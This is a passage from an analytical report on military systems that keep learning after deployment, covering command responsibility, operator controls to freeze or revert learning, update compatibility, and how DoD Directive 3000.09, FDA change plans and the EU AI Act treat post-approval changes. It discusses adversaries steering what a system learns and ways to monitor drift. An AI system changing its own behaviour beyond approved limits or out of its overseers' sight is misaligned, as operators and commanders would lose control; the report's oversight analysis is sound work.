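Giving commanders a choice over learning also affects what they are responsible for. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a guide for military lawyers, Letendre (2020) states that commanders remain legally, and sometimes criminally, responsible for the proper use of autonomous weapons, even as operators move further from individual decisions. Letendre also tells lawyers to ask engineers how a human can check whether the system has learned the proper lessons.

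Jensen and Sharp argue that commanders who cannot control a weapon, or at least turn it off, cannot be held responsible when it goes wrong. They also argue that some aspects of a weapon's design are outside a commander's control and so do not create command responsibility, just as unforeseeable weather does not.

Behaviour learned under a commander's permission falls somewhere between use and design. The commander did not write the learning algorithm, but did choose the level and the missions, and perhaps the ratings. Three versions of an accident with the landing aircraft show how responsibility might shift:

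- The commander sends the aircraft, at level 2, to a 900-metre runway, although that level requires 1,000 metres. It overruns. This is improper use, and the commander is responsible.
- The commander follows every condition, but the aircraft learns a permitted combination of settings that the testers wrongly judged safe. The fault lies mainly with the people who tested and approved it.
- Operators report several strange landings, and the commander leaves the level unchanged without asking why. The aircraft stayed within its permitted range, but the commander had a warning and the power to act on it.

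The last case is the hardest, because strange landings may be what the owner hoped the aircraft would learn. A court or an inquiry would presumably ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the commander knew. It would struggle to answer without a record of which level was in force, who chose it, and what the system had learned by then.

A commander who influences what a system learns could also be responsible for it. If a commander gives high ratings to attacks that ignored a required safe distance, and the system learns to ignore it, the commander has done something close to training subordinates badly. Saying that nobody ordered the system to behave that way would be a weak defence.

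Operators need some protection if they are to use their power to reduce learning. Jensen and Sharp recall a Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent missile attack, although the computer rated its data as highly reliable. There was no attack. They argue that people will seldom overrule a machine with a good record unless their superiors encourage them to. They would still hold people responsible for wrongful interventions, but not for those that were justified in the circumstances, even if they turned out badly. The same standard would suit an operator who freezes a system after seeing something odd and later finds that the system was right.

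## What the operator's interface must show and allow

An operator who notices something odd needs to find out quickly whether the system is still learning, what it has already changed and how to undo it. An interface with five settings could provide this. There seems to be no fielded example, but crews already have similar controls over what automatic weapons may do. Before each deployment of a warship with the Aegis combat system, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew draws up packages of automatic behaviour that the captain can then activate (Feldman, Dant and Massey, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, 2019). Some ships also carry automatic guns as a last defence against missiles. Operators set the range of speeds and approach angles that these guns respond to, and can physically disable a gun that ignores their commands (Schraagen, *Bounded Autonomy*).

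### Five settings

As with the levels described earlier, the operator could always choose less learning but would need the commander's permission for more.

| Setting | What the system does | What the operator sees | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning off | Acts on its present version and stores nothing to learn from | The version in use and how it differs from the approved one | It carries on unchanged |
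| Record only | Acts on its present version and stores its results | The same, plus what it has recorded | It keeps recording and marks the data from the outage |
| Propose changes | Works out changes but does not apply them | Each proposal, with its effects and evidence | It holds its proposals, and silence never counts as approval |
| Learn within limits | Applies changes itself, up to the level the commander chose | Each change, the level in force and the distance to the limit | It switches to record only, unless the commander authorised more before the mission |
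| Revert | Restores the approved version and stops learning | "Ordered", then "restored" once the system confirms it | It completes any order it has received and stays on the approved version |

"Learning off" and "revert" are easy to confuse. If the landing aircraft has learned to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, it will keep braking at that rate with learning off. The screen therefore has to show which version is in use as well as whether learning is on.

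Some orders can't take effect at once. Switching the brakes from one version to another halfway through a landing could be more dangerous than landing with either version, so the aircraft should stop first. Until then, the screen should show both the requested setting and the one still in force. An operator who orders the aircraft to revert just before the radio link fails also can't know whether the order arrived.

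A lost link should not trigger a reversion by itself. If it did, an opponent could restore the approved version at will by jamming the link, and on a hot runway that version overheats the landing aircraft's brakes. The aircraft only needs to stop learning while nobody can watch it. A radar jammer may need to go on learning, because it could easily lose its link just as it meets an unknown radar. The commander would have to authorise that beforehand. When the link returns, the operator should see what changed during the outage before allowing any more learning.

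### Showing what has changed

Suppose the aircraft is flying from a 1,000-metre runway at level 2, which lets it reduce its braking to 2.4. After several hot afternoons it has settled on 2.5 for hot runways. The main display could look like this:

| | Approved version | Present version |
|---|---|---|
| Braking on cool runways | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Braking on hot runways | 3 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Stopping distance on hot runways | 600 m | 720 m |
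| Runway left over, out of 1,000 m | 400 m | 280 m |
| Average rate of brake heating on hot runways | 100% | 83% |

The operator also needs to know how close the aircraft is to its limit. It has used 83 per cent of the reduction that level 2 allows, and because level 2 permits a change of 0.1 per landing, it could reach the limit on its next landing. "One landing from the limit" is a better warning than the percentage, which may suggest that there is some room left.

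The interface must present the evidence with similar care. By the earlier arithmetic, 14 clean landings at the present setting rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent, so a screen that shows "14 out of 14 successful" makes the new braking look safer than the evidence supports. The count should include only landings since the last change.

Feldman and colleagues want intelligent weapons to be able to show the sources they learned a behaviour from. For the landing aircraft, these would be the hot landings that led to the change. An engineer who checked them might notice that half came from a day when a temperature sensor was faulty.

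For a neural network, the software could run the old and new versions on recorded situations, much as in a shadow trial, and list their disagreements, with the most serious first. The operator of a minehunting vehicle could look at every sonar contact that the old version called a mine and the new one calls a rock. The list can only include situations that somebody has recorded.

There is some evidence that explanations of this kind help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which 131 students used an automated adviser to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. Each student did half the missions with a less transparent display and half with a more transparent one. About half the students also saw how confident the adviser was. Greater transparency helped them judge when to use the advice, but the confidence information did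 not. This favours telling the operator that the aircraft now needs 720 metres, and why, over showing that it is "94 per cent confident". However, the adviser did not learn during use, and the students were under less pressure than a crew would be.

### Updates that contradict experience

An update can make a system more accurate and still make its operator's knowledge of it wrong. People who make decisions with an AI's advice learn from experience where the AI tends to fail. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate version can lower the team's performance, because it may fail in cases where people have learned to rely on it.

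For example, suppose a minehunting vehicle classifies 600 contacts on sand and 400 on silt. It gets every contact on sand right but only 200 of those on silt, so its accuracy is 80 per cent. Its operator knows this, accepts its answers on sand and checks every contact on silt. If the operator makes no mistakes, the team gets all 1,000 right. After an update, the vehicle gets 370 contacts right on silt but only 480 on sand, so its accuracy rises to 85 per cent. But the operator still accepts its answers on sand, so the team now makes 120 mistakes and its accuracy falls from 100 to 88 per cent.

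Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If h₁ is the old version, h₂ the new one and y the correct answer for a case x, then

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases where h₁(x) = y and h₂(x) = y) / (cases where h₁(x) = y)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. In the example, the old version was right 800 times. If the new version still gets the same 200 silt contacts right, it keeps 680 of those 800 correct answers and scores 0.85.

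On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that current learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates. They therefore added a penalty for new errors to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right)

A larger λ makes the update more compatible but possibly less accurate. Across different datasets, this approach produced updates that were more compatible but still accurate.

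The score does not show where the new errors are. If the update had introduced its 120 new errors on silt instead of sand, the score would still be 0.85, but the operator would have caught them all. The interface should therefore show in which situations the system has become less reliable. This is possible only where somebody has the correct answers, which for sonar contacts may mean waiting until divers have inspected them.

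Even a change that breaks no limit can surprise an operator. An operator who has often watched the aircraft land and stop in 600 metres may expect it to leave the runway at a turning 650 metres along, and send a truck to the next turning. But the aircraft now brakes differently, so it rolls past the first turning and has to use the one where the truck is.

### Helping to shape the behaviour

Operators might know a system better if they had helped to train it. In *Human interactive machine learning for trust in teams of autonomous robots*, Gutzwiller and Reeder (2017) had people guide an evolutionary algorithm as it developed plans for searching an area with unmanned vehicles. The participants later chose these plans over plans evolved without human input, but trusted them slightly less. In their 2021 study, described earlier, they found both greater preference and greater trust. In both studies,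 people could tell the two kinds of behaviour apart. That ability may be more useful to an operator than extra trust, because a person who recognises a system's usual behaviour is more likely to notice when it changes.

Other experiments have not found the gain in trust. *This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) studied 40 infantry Marines. One group played a computer game in which they supposedly trained a small ground robot, and the other used a game to learn what an off-the-shelf robot could do. A real robot then scouted a courtyard and cleared a building while each Marine worked on another task. In fact, a researcher drove the robot for both groups and, for the first group, imitated the style each Marine had shown in the game.

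Trust averaged 4.79 out of 7 among the Marines who thought they had trained the robot and 4.96 among the others. Both groups glanced at its camera picture about 37 times. Twelve of 19 in the first group chose the autonomous mode over remote control, compared with nine of 21 in the second, but chance could explain that difference in a sample this small. The clearest result was that the first group spent 28 per cent longer on the game.

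Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that correcting a system can lower people's trust in it. They showed 153 people 90 pictures in which an AI had supposedly marked the human faces. About half corrected its mistakes and believed it would learn from the corrections. The rest only said whether each picture was marked correctly. Everyone saw 18 pictures with mistakes, but depending on the participant, the system's accuracy over three rounds rose from 70 to 90 per cent, stayed at 80, or fell from 90 to 70. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember a mistake better if they have had to correct it.

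These results may be compatible, since choosing the best of several search plans draws attention to what a system does well, while correcting it draws attention to its faults. But this is only a guess, because the tasks differed in many other ways. In *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership* (Dalangin, Gordon and Roy, 2024), people trained an AI to play Tetris, and their trust rose with their satisfaction during the training but not with how well the AI finally played. An operator who enjoyed training a system may therefore trust a poor one. It is better to involve operators so that they learn to recognise the system's behaviour than to raise their trust in it.

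### Starting from human examples

FALCONET, the training method mentioned earlier, is meant to make behaviour recognisable from the start. The software scores each controller first on how closely it matches people's decisions and then, in the practice phase, only on its performance. Practice prepares the controller for situations missing from the human examples, where one trained only to imitate people might act unpredictably. The human examples steer it away from habits such as driving backwards. Without them, Lange and colleagues say, a designer could forbid such habits only by thinking of each one in advance.

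*Building High-Performing Human-Like Tactical Agents Through Observation and Experience* (2011) reports that practice improved the controllers' performance without making them much less human-like, but the training period was limited. Over months of field learning the resemblance could fade, since practice rewards only results. The owner could check for this by replaying the original human examples at intervals and displaying how often the present version makes the same choice as the human. A falling score would show operators that their sense of what is normal is out of date, though not that the system had got worse.

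In *Building and Improving Tactical Agents in Real Time through a Haptic-Based Interface*, Stein and Gonzalez (2015) used a motorised joystick that moved as a simulated agent steered, so instructors could feel what the agent was doing. To correct the agent, the instructor held down a trigger and pushed against the joystick, and a harder push gave the agent a larger penalty. An instructor who thought a session had gone badly could restore the agent to its state at the start of that session.

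After 20 sessions of 30 seconds each, the best agents trained from scratch to chase a moving target did better than both of their instructors. They were only fairly competent at herding simulated sheep, and the method failed in some other cases. The agent that the instructor corrected least did not always do the task best, so an operator choosing which version to keep should see each version's results as well as the record of corrections.

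### What a rating means

If the interface lets operators rate what a system does, the software has to interpret those ratings, and people do not give the same action the same rating every time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In fact the dog's moves were fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it either crossed the forbidden squares, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour. People rated each step from −50 to 50, and the first step of that last detour received these average ratings:

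| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden squares | 9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it when it was not. The last two averages do not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that people grade improvement finely.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such a rating as an advantage:

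A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward, as in Q-learning, and V(s) is the reward expected if the system behaves as it usually does. Suppose a certain landing is worth 6. If the aircraft's usual landing is worth 4, the operator rates this one +2. Once the usual landing is worth 8, the operator rates the same landing −2. For software that treats ratings as fixed scores, these two would be contradictory. Such software may also unlearn a good habit when people stop praising the habit because they have come to expect it.

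Their algorithm, COACH, changes a system's behaviour in proportion to the rating, on the assumption that ratings are advantages. They used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. But *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can perform poorly under three kinds of feedback, including advantages, and proves that a modified version converges for all three.

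An interface can reduce the ambiguity by showing the operator a definite question, such as "Was this landing better than the last one?", and storing each answer with the version that made the landing. It also has to allow for the operator's reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, in which an aircraft moving at 60 metres per second covers 12 to 48 metres. Without a correction, the software could apply a complaint about a hard touchdown to the braking that followed.

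### Losing track of the setting

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, and 87 people died. French investigators thought it likely that the pilots had meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a mode that treated their entry as 3,300 feet per minute, which made the descent about four times as steep. The display showed "−3.3" in the angle mode and "−33" in the descent-rate mode. Airbus later changed it to show the rate of descent with all four digits.

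The same confusion could arise with a learning system. "Braking 2.5" is only a suggestion under "propose changes", but under "learn within limits" the aircraft will land using that value. The two displays should look different, and the first should show "proposed 2.5, flying 3.0". The screen should always show the name of the active setting in words. If the software changes the setting itself, for example after losing the link, it should sound an alert and keep a notice on the screen until the operator acknowledges it.

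Commanders could also switch off settings that a mission doesn't need, so that operators have fewer to confuse. Trainers can test the display by pausing a simulator and asking the operator what braking the aircraft will use on its next landing. They ask about the braking because an operator may be able to read out the name of the setting without knowing what it does.

### Approving by habit

Lange and colleagues cite research showing that people who supervise automation can miss its failures or follow its recommendations blindly. This danger grows under "propose changes" as the proposals get better. If 49 out of 50 are good, an operator who approves all 50 unread will be wrong only once, and the record of approvals will look excellent.

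A unit could measure how attentively an operator reviews proposals by adding bad ones to the list and making sure that the software can never install them. If the operator approves eight of 20 planted proposals, a similar share of the real bad proposals is probably getting through. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. The planted proposals have to be as hard to spot as the real bad ones, and they take up some of the operator's time.

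The timing and form of a request matter too. Yurkovich and colleagues propose that a robot should change its behaviour only after it has demonstrated the new behaviour in simulation and a person has then approved it during a tactical pause or rest period. The landing aircraft could show its new 720-metre stop beside the old one, on both wet and dry runways. Such a demonstration should make it harder to approve a change without understanding it, but the experiment with the Marines did not include one.

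Asking fewer questions could also help. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* describes a robot that chooses when to ask a person for feedback and in what form, by weighing what it expects to learn against the effort of asking. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, the method helped the robot avoid harmful side effects, and participants in the arm study trusted it more. Biased answers can still mislead it. A system that chooses its own questions may also fail to ask about a change its owner would consider important, so approval should always be required for some changes, such as any that lengthen the landing roll.

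### Trust that outlasts the behaviour

People may notice that a system has changed without trusting it any differently. Participants in the face-marking experiment could tell whether accuracy had risen or fallen, but Honeycutt and colleagues found no significant effect of the change on trust. Everyone had seen the same number of mistakes, so trust would not differ if people judged the system by its whole record. But once a system has changed, its latest round is the better guide. A system whose accuracy has just fallen from 90 to 70 per cent deserves less trust on the next picture than one whose accuracy has just risen from 70 to 90. The interface should therefore show the record since the last change first, and the lifetime record well below it.

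Software can also check for misplaced trust. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes a method that compares the automation's chance of success with the person's chance of success by hand. Suppose an update lowers a minehunting vehicle's success rate on silt from 90 to 60 per cent, while its operator would be right 80 per cent of the time. An operator who keeps accepting the vehicle's answers on silt is trusting it too much, and the software can show a prompt. In an experiment with a simulated inspection drone, simple prompts of this kind helped people who relied on the automation too much.

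An operator may have other good reasons to rely on the vehicle, such as a second task that matters more. The method can allow for this by multiplying the operator's chance of success by a factor γ. With γ = 0.7, the operator's 80 per cent counts as 56, so the method no longer treats accepting the vehicle's 60 per cent as a mistake. The method depends on knowing how well the automation is performing now, which is hard to establish soon after a change.

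Practice is a more direct check. After the landing aircraft changes its braking, its operator could mark where it will stop in a few simulated landings on hot runways before watching each one. If the operator keeps marking 600 metres, the unit could keep the aircraft on its approved braking until the operator learns to expect 720.

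## What current rules allow to change after approval

Levels, checks and settings like these are useful only if the rules let a system change after approval. Few rules mention learning. Most deal with changes in general, and their drafters seem to have pictured an engineer who decides on a change, makes it and sends it for testing. The important questions for field learning are which changes can take effect without a new approval and who decides whether a particular change qualifies.

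### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose targets and attack them by itself after somebody has switched it on. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as many guided missiles, but not unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities. An unarmed landing aircraft or minehunting vehicle could therefore learn without violating the directive, although other rules, such as those on airworthiness, would still apply.

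Section 3 of the directive covers changes made after initial operational testing, the first full trials under realistic conditions. "Any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate verification, validation and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers should use automated tools whenever feasible and must identify any new "operating states". Each new or revised state needs further tests to establish how the weapon behaves in it. If the "state transition matrix" changes, the whole system may need operational testing again.

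The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". The matrix describes which states the system can move between. An invented gun that defends a ship against missiles and drones might have this one, where 1 means that a move is possible and 0 that it is not:

| From | To watching | To tracking | To firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 1 | 1 | 0 |
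| Tracking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Firing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gun has to track an object before it fires. If it learns to fire at very fast missiles without tracking them first, the Pentagon may have to test the whole gun again.

Now suppose the gun learns to fire on weaker evidence. It used to fire when its recognition software scored an object 0.9 as a missile, and now it fires at 0.7. The matrix hasn't changed, but the gun may now shoot down a helicopter.

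Whether lowering the threshold creates a revised operating state depends on how one reads the definition. The threshold is a variable, as is every weight in a neural network. If all variables count, each update creates a revised state that needs its own tests, and a gun that updated its weights once a second would create 86,400 revised states a day. If only watching, tracking and firing count, the network could change completely without creating a revised state. The directive also requires testers to identify "other relevant changes", which would include the lower threshold, but they can identify it only if they know to look for it.

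### Whether continuous learning can comply

The directive does not ban continuous learning. The natural reading of Section 3 is that the tests must come before a change takes effect, but the section does not state this outright. It also leaves much to the discretion of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing across the Pentagon and directs what happens after the initial trials.

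A developer could argue that the testers approved the gun together with a range of learning. If they tested it at every threshold from 0.85 to 0.95, a move from 0.9 to 0.88 does not change the system they approved. The levels proposed earlier for the landing aircraft rely on the same argument. The argument is reasonable for a single threshold, but nobody can test the whole range of a network with millions of weights.

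The re-testing requirement also leaves some room for change, because testers have to show only that critical safety features still work, not that the whole weapon performs as it did. If separate software stops the gun from firing towards friendly ships, and nothing the gun learns can alter that software, testers could quickly confirm that this feature is intact. But the ability to tell a missile from a helicopter is surely a critical safety feature too, and it depends on the part that learns.

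Other requirements favour a different approach, in which people who have noticed a fault retrain the weapon. Tests must confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". For weapons that need approval from senior officials, those officials must also verify before fielding that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. These requirements don't shorten the tests that follow retraining, so if engineers retrain a model in six hours and testers need six weeks, the weapon keeps its fault for six weeks.

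Learning within a narrow, tested range could probably comply with Section 3, but unrestricted learning could not, because the weapon would have changed again before anyone had characterised its latest state.

### When senior officials must look again

Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development begins and another before fielding. Two under secretaries of defence and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at the first review. At the second, a different under secretary replaces one of the original two.

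Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. The directive gives no measure of "substantially". It compares the modified weapon with the version that officials approved rather than the most recent one, so a series of small changes could add up to a substantial one, though someone has to track their combined effect.

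Whether a change needs a new senior review depends on the scope of the original approval, so much depends on how the officials word it. They could approve a gun "with a firing threshold between 0.85 and 0.95", and learning inside that range would then need no new senior review. The directive neither describes such an approval nor rules one out. The licence that Tate and colleagues proposed would similarly state how much a system may learn.

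Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. The exemptions include supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at equipment and not at people. If the invented gun was approved under this exemption, learning could affect its status as follows:

| What the gun learns | New tests | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| To recognise the same missiles sooner | Yes, of its safety features and any revised state | No |
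| To fire without tracking first | Yes, perhaps of the whole gun | No |
| To fire at people in small boats | Yes | Yes, because the exemption covers only equipment |
| To select and engage targets with no operator supervising | Yes | Yes, because the exemption requires supervision |

The 2023 version of the directive widened the exemptions. Supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles no longer need the review if they fire only at equipment, as the analyst Zachary Kallenborn pointed out to Breaking Defense. The jammer that has to learn an unknown radar within a minute may also be exempt, because the directive exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. It would still need new tests after a change, which is a harder requirement for a jammer to meet than the review.

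Under the directive, a commander may allow less learning than a weapon's approval permits, but not more. The heads of the combatant commands, which run US military operations, must use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. They must also ensure that nobody, without specific approval, modifies an exempt weapon in a way that ends its exemption. The interface must show operators the system's status and give them clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. If learning counts as a function, they must be able to switch it off.

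The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention Section 3, so the duty to re-test appears to still apply. Congress has taken an interest in these waivers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the title of *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* as "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09".

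Lawyers must separately review the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of a weapon. It is unclear whether this wording covers a change that the weapon made on its own and nobody intended. It would be safest for lawyers to review the whole range of permitted learning at the start.

### What testers must plan for

The Department of Defense's manual for operational testers, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), comes closer to describing field learning. It requires testers to characterise unexpected behaviour as a system "learns and changes its behavior" in response to the data it meets, so it evidently anticipates that some systems will change in use. But the manual excludes generative AI, the technology behind today's language-model agents, as well as reinforcement learning, as noted earlier.

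The manual requires the programme manager, who runs the weapon's development and upkeep, to choose and write down in advance which events will trigger new operational tests after fielding. For the ship's gun, the list might include a fall of two points in accuracy on a reserved set of recordings, or any change to the firing threshold. A well-chosen list would catch drift that no single update reveals. But if the manager carelessly listed only new software releases, a gun that taught itself would never trigger a test.

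Managers must also plan how to prevent battlefield data from harming the model's behaviour. Testers have to track versions of the data and the model, relate changes in performance to earlier tests, and help detect drift promptly. They must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode when performance becomes a problem. These duties cover much of what an owner would need to manage a learning weapon, but the manual doesn't state how much a weapon may change before its earlier test results no longer apply.

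The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers adds methods such as continuous testing, but it is only advice, so programmes must still follow the directive.

### The complaint that testing blocks learning

US Army captain Jason Nunes argues that the directive should drop its testing requirement. He makes the case in *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, an undated article for AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. Machine learning improves software through many small modifications, and Nunes thinks having to test after each one cancels the benefit. He says dropping the requirement would make weapons quicker to improve, free programmers for other work and help the United States stay ahead of China. He answers the worry about unexpected behaviour by pointing to a rule that a human must order any use of force.

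The directive contains no such rule. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. Even when a person orders each attack, that person relies on what the software reports, so the order is a weak safeguard if the software has learned to classify a helicopter as a missile.

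A reader who had served at the Air Force's operational test centre commented below the article that programme managers had always pressed for faster testing and that the lessons of the past were worth remembering. The reader cited the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo, which failed repeatedly in the Second World War and let many Japanese ships survive. The reader also cited the 737 Max, writing that Boeing had not believed the plane's software needed more testing.

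Both examples concern systems that people designed and then tested too little, so they support testing in general more than testing after every small update. Nunes has a point about the delay that would cause. If an automated set of tests takes 20 minutes, a weapon can adopt at most 72 updates a day. That is plenty for a minehunting vehicle, but a jammer with one minute to respond can't wait for the tests. Testing a range of possible learned changes beforehand would be better than dropping the tests, at least for the few functions that can't wait.

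Misunderstanding may also hold programmes back. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive argues in War on the Rocks that myths about the policy create "imaginary — and then real — barriers". Many people inside the Pentagon believed the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons altogether. A programme manager could just as easily assume the directive prohibits learning.

A shortage of testing capacity makes it harder to change a weapon after approval. *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes John Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, as saying that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the operational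 test office by two-thirds. That office directs the re-testing of changed weapons, so after such a cut it would have to delay changes or examine them less closely.

### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be "steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It doesn't mention systems that learn in use, but an owner who couldn't see what a weapon had learned, or couldn't undo it, would have trouble meeting that definition.

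The memorandum also forbids any arrangement that lets a company or an adversary "materially modify" a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is probably aimed at suppliers who change their software remotely, but its wording also seems to cover an opponent who uses decoys to teach a system a bad habit, as with the 99 harmless drones described earlier. If it does, the government would have to limit what a weapon can learn from an enemy.

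The deadline for the update passed on 3 September 2026. As of early December there seems to be no public replacement, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon is late or has a new text it has not released. In March, before the order, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. The 2023 rules on change are therefore the most recent that outsiders can examine, and there is still no known public American rule written for weapons that learn in the field.

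Two proposals for the new text concern its definitions. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating them because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. CSIS would go further and treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would matter for learning because developers may retrain targeting software far more often than they alter a missile, and each new version could then need re-testing under Section 3.

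Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the revision. In a 12 June letter, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents. The warning applies especially to weapons that learn, because an adversary can influence what they learn as well as what their sensors detect.

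Congress may also write its own rules. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law, which would make it harder for a later defence secretary to relax the review by rewriting the directive. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and would create a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For a learning weapon, a useful targeting record would have to identify which version of the system made each choice.

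### Who decides under the new command

The Pentagon is changing who manages its drones. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is meant to link operators with entrepreneurs in fast cycles of adaptation and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

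The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't yet exist. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to start operating. The memo includes a plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of 2026. If Congress passes no law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

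Neither announcement appears to change the approvals required by Directive 3000.09. As a combatant command, the new body would have to follow the rule against modifying weapons beyond what was approved, and the same senior officials would still conduct the reviews.

The new command's planned "service-like authorities" could nevertheless change who tests a weapon after an update. The directive makes the army, navy and air force responsible for testing changes to their weapons and monitoring when more tests are needed. It gives the same responsibility to Special Operations Command, a combatant command that buys some of its own equipment. If the new command gets similar powers, one organisation might develop a weapon, use it and re-test it after it has learned. Updates would reach units faster, but a commander under pressure to field them would have authority over many of the people checking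 them. Outside oversight from the operational test office would then matter more, but that office faces a large cut.

### Pre-approved changes in medicine

American medical regulators have a procedure that the weapons directive lacks. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer may later make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that each plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

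Take a hypothetical program that looks for strokes on brain scans. The manufacturer expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner, so its plan allows engineers to retrain the program on scans from that machine, but not to add a new use, such as finding tumours.

The protocol reserves 400 scans of stroke patients, which the engineers can't use for training. If the retrained program detects a share p of these strokes, testers calculate a cautious lower estimate of its true detection rate:

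p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/400)

This estimate must be at least 88 per cent. The program must also detect at least 85 per cent of strokes on scans from each type of machine. A similar rule limits false alarms.

The first retrained version detects 360 of the 400 strokes. That is 90 per cent, the same rate as the original, but the lower estimate is only 87.5, so the manufacturer can't install it. A second version detects 368, or 92 per cent, with a lower estimate of 89.8. It passes the overall test. But 50 of the 400 scans came from the new scanner, and it detected only 41 of those strokes, or 82 per cent, so it fails too. The engineers collect more scans from the new machine and train a third version. It detects 370 strokes in all, 46 of them on the new scanner, and meets the limit on false alarms. The manufacturer can now install it, tell the hospitals what has changed and keep a record, with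 no new application. (It would need fresh test scans for later updates, or repeated attempts could eventually produce a version that passes by luck.)

In this example, people retrain the program and test it before release. The FDA's guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals, so a plan could in principle allow some field learning. The manufacturer would still have to specify the changes and show how it will test them, so a plan to "improve with experience" would not be specific enough.

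The law also keeps small losses in successive updates from lowering the standard for new devices. Manufacturers can get many medical devices cleared by showing that each is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally cleared.

The Pentagon could use a similar plan for weapons without changing much of Directive 3000.09. Senior officials would approve the permitted changes as part of the weapon's scope, and the test office would approve the protocol. The plan would work best for recognition software, because engineers can set aside recordings with known contents for testing, and less well for tactics, because no set of saved examples can show how an enemy will respond to a new tactic.

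### European law and aviation

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification to a high-risk AI system. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. When a system keeps learning in use, its changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents at the first assessment. This is much like the FDA's approach, except that in many cases the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body approves the plan.

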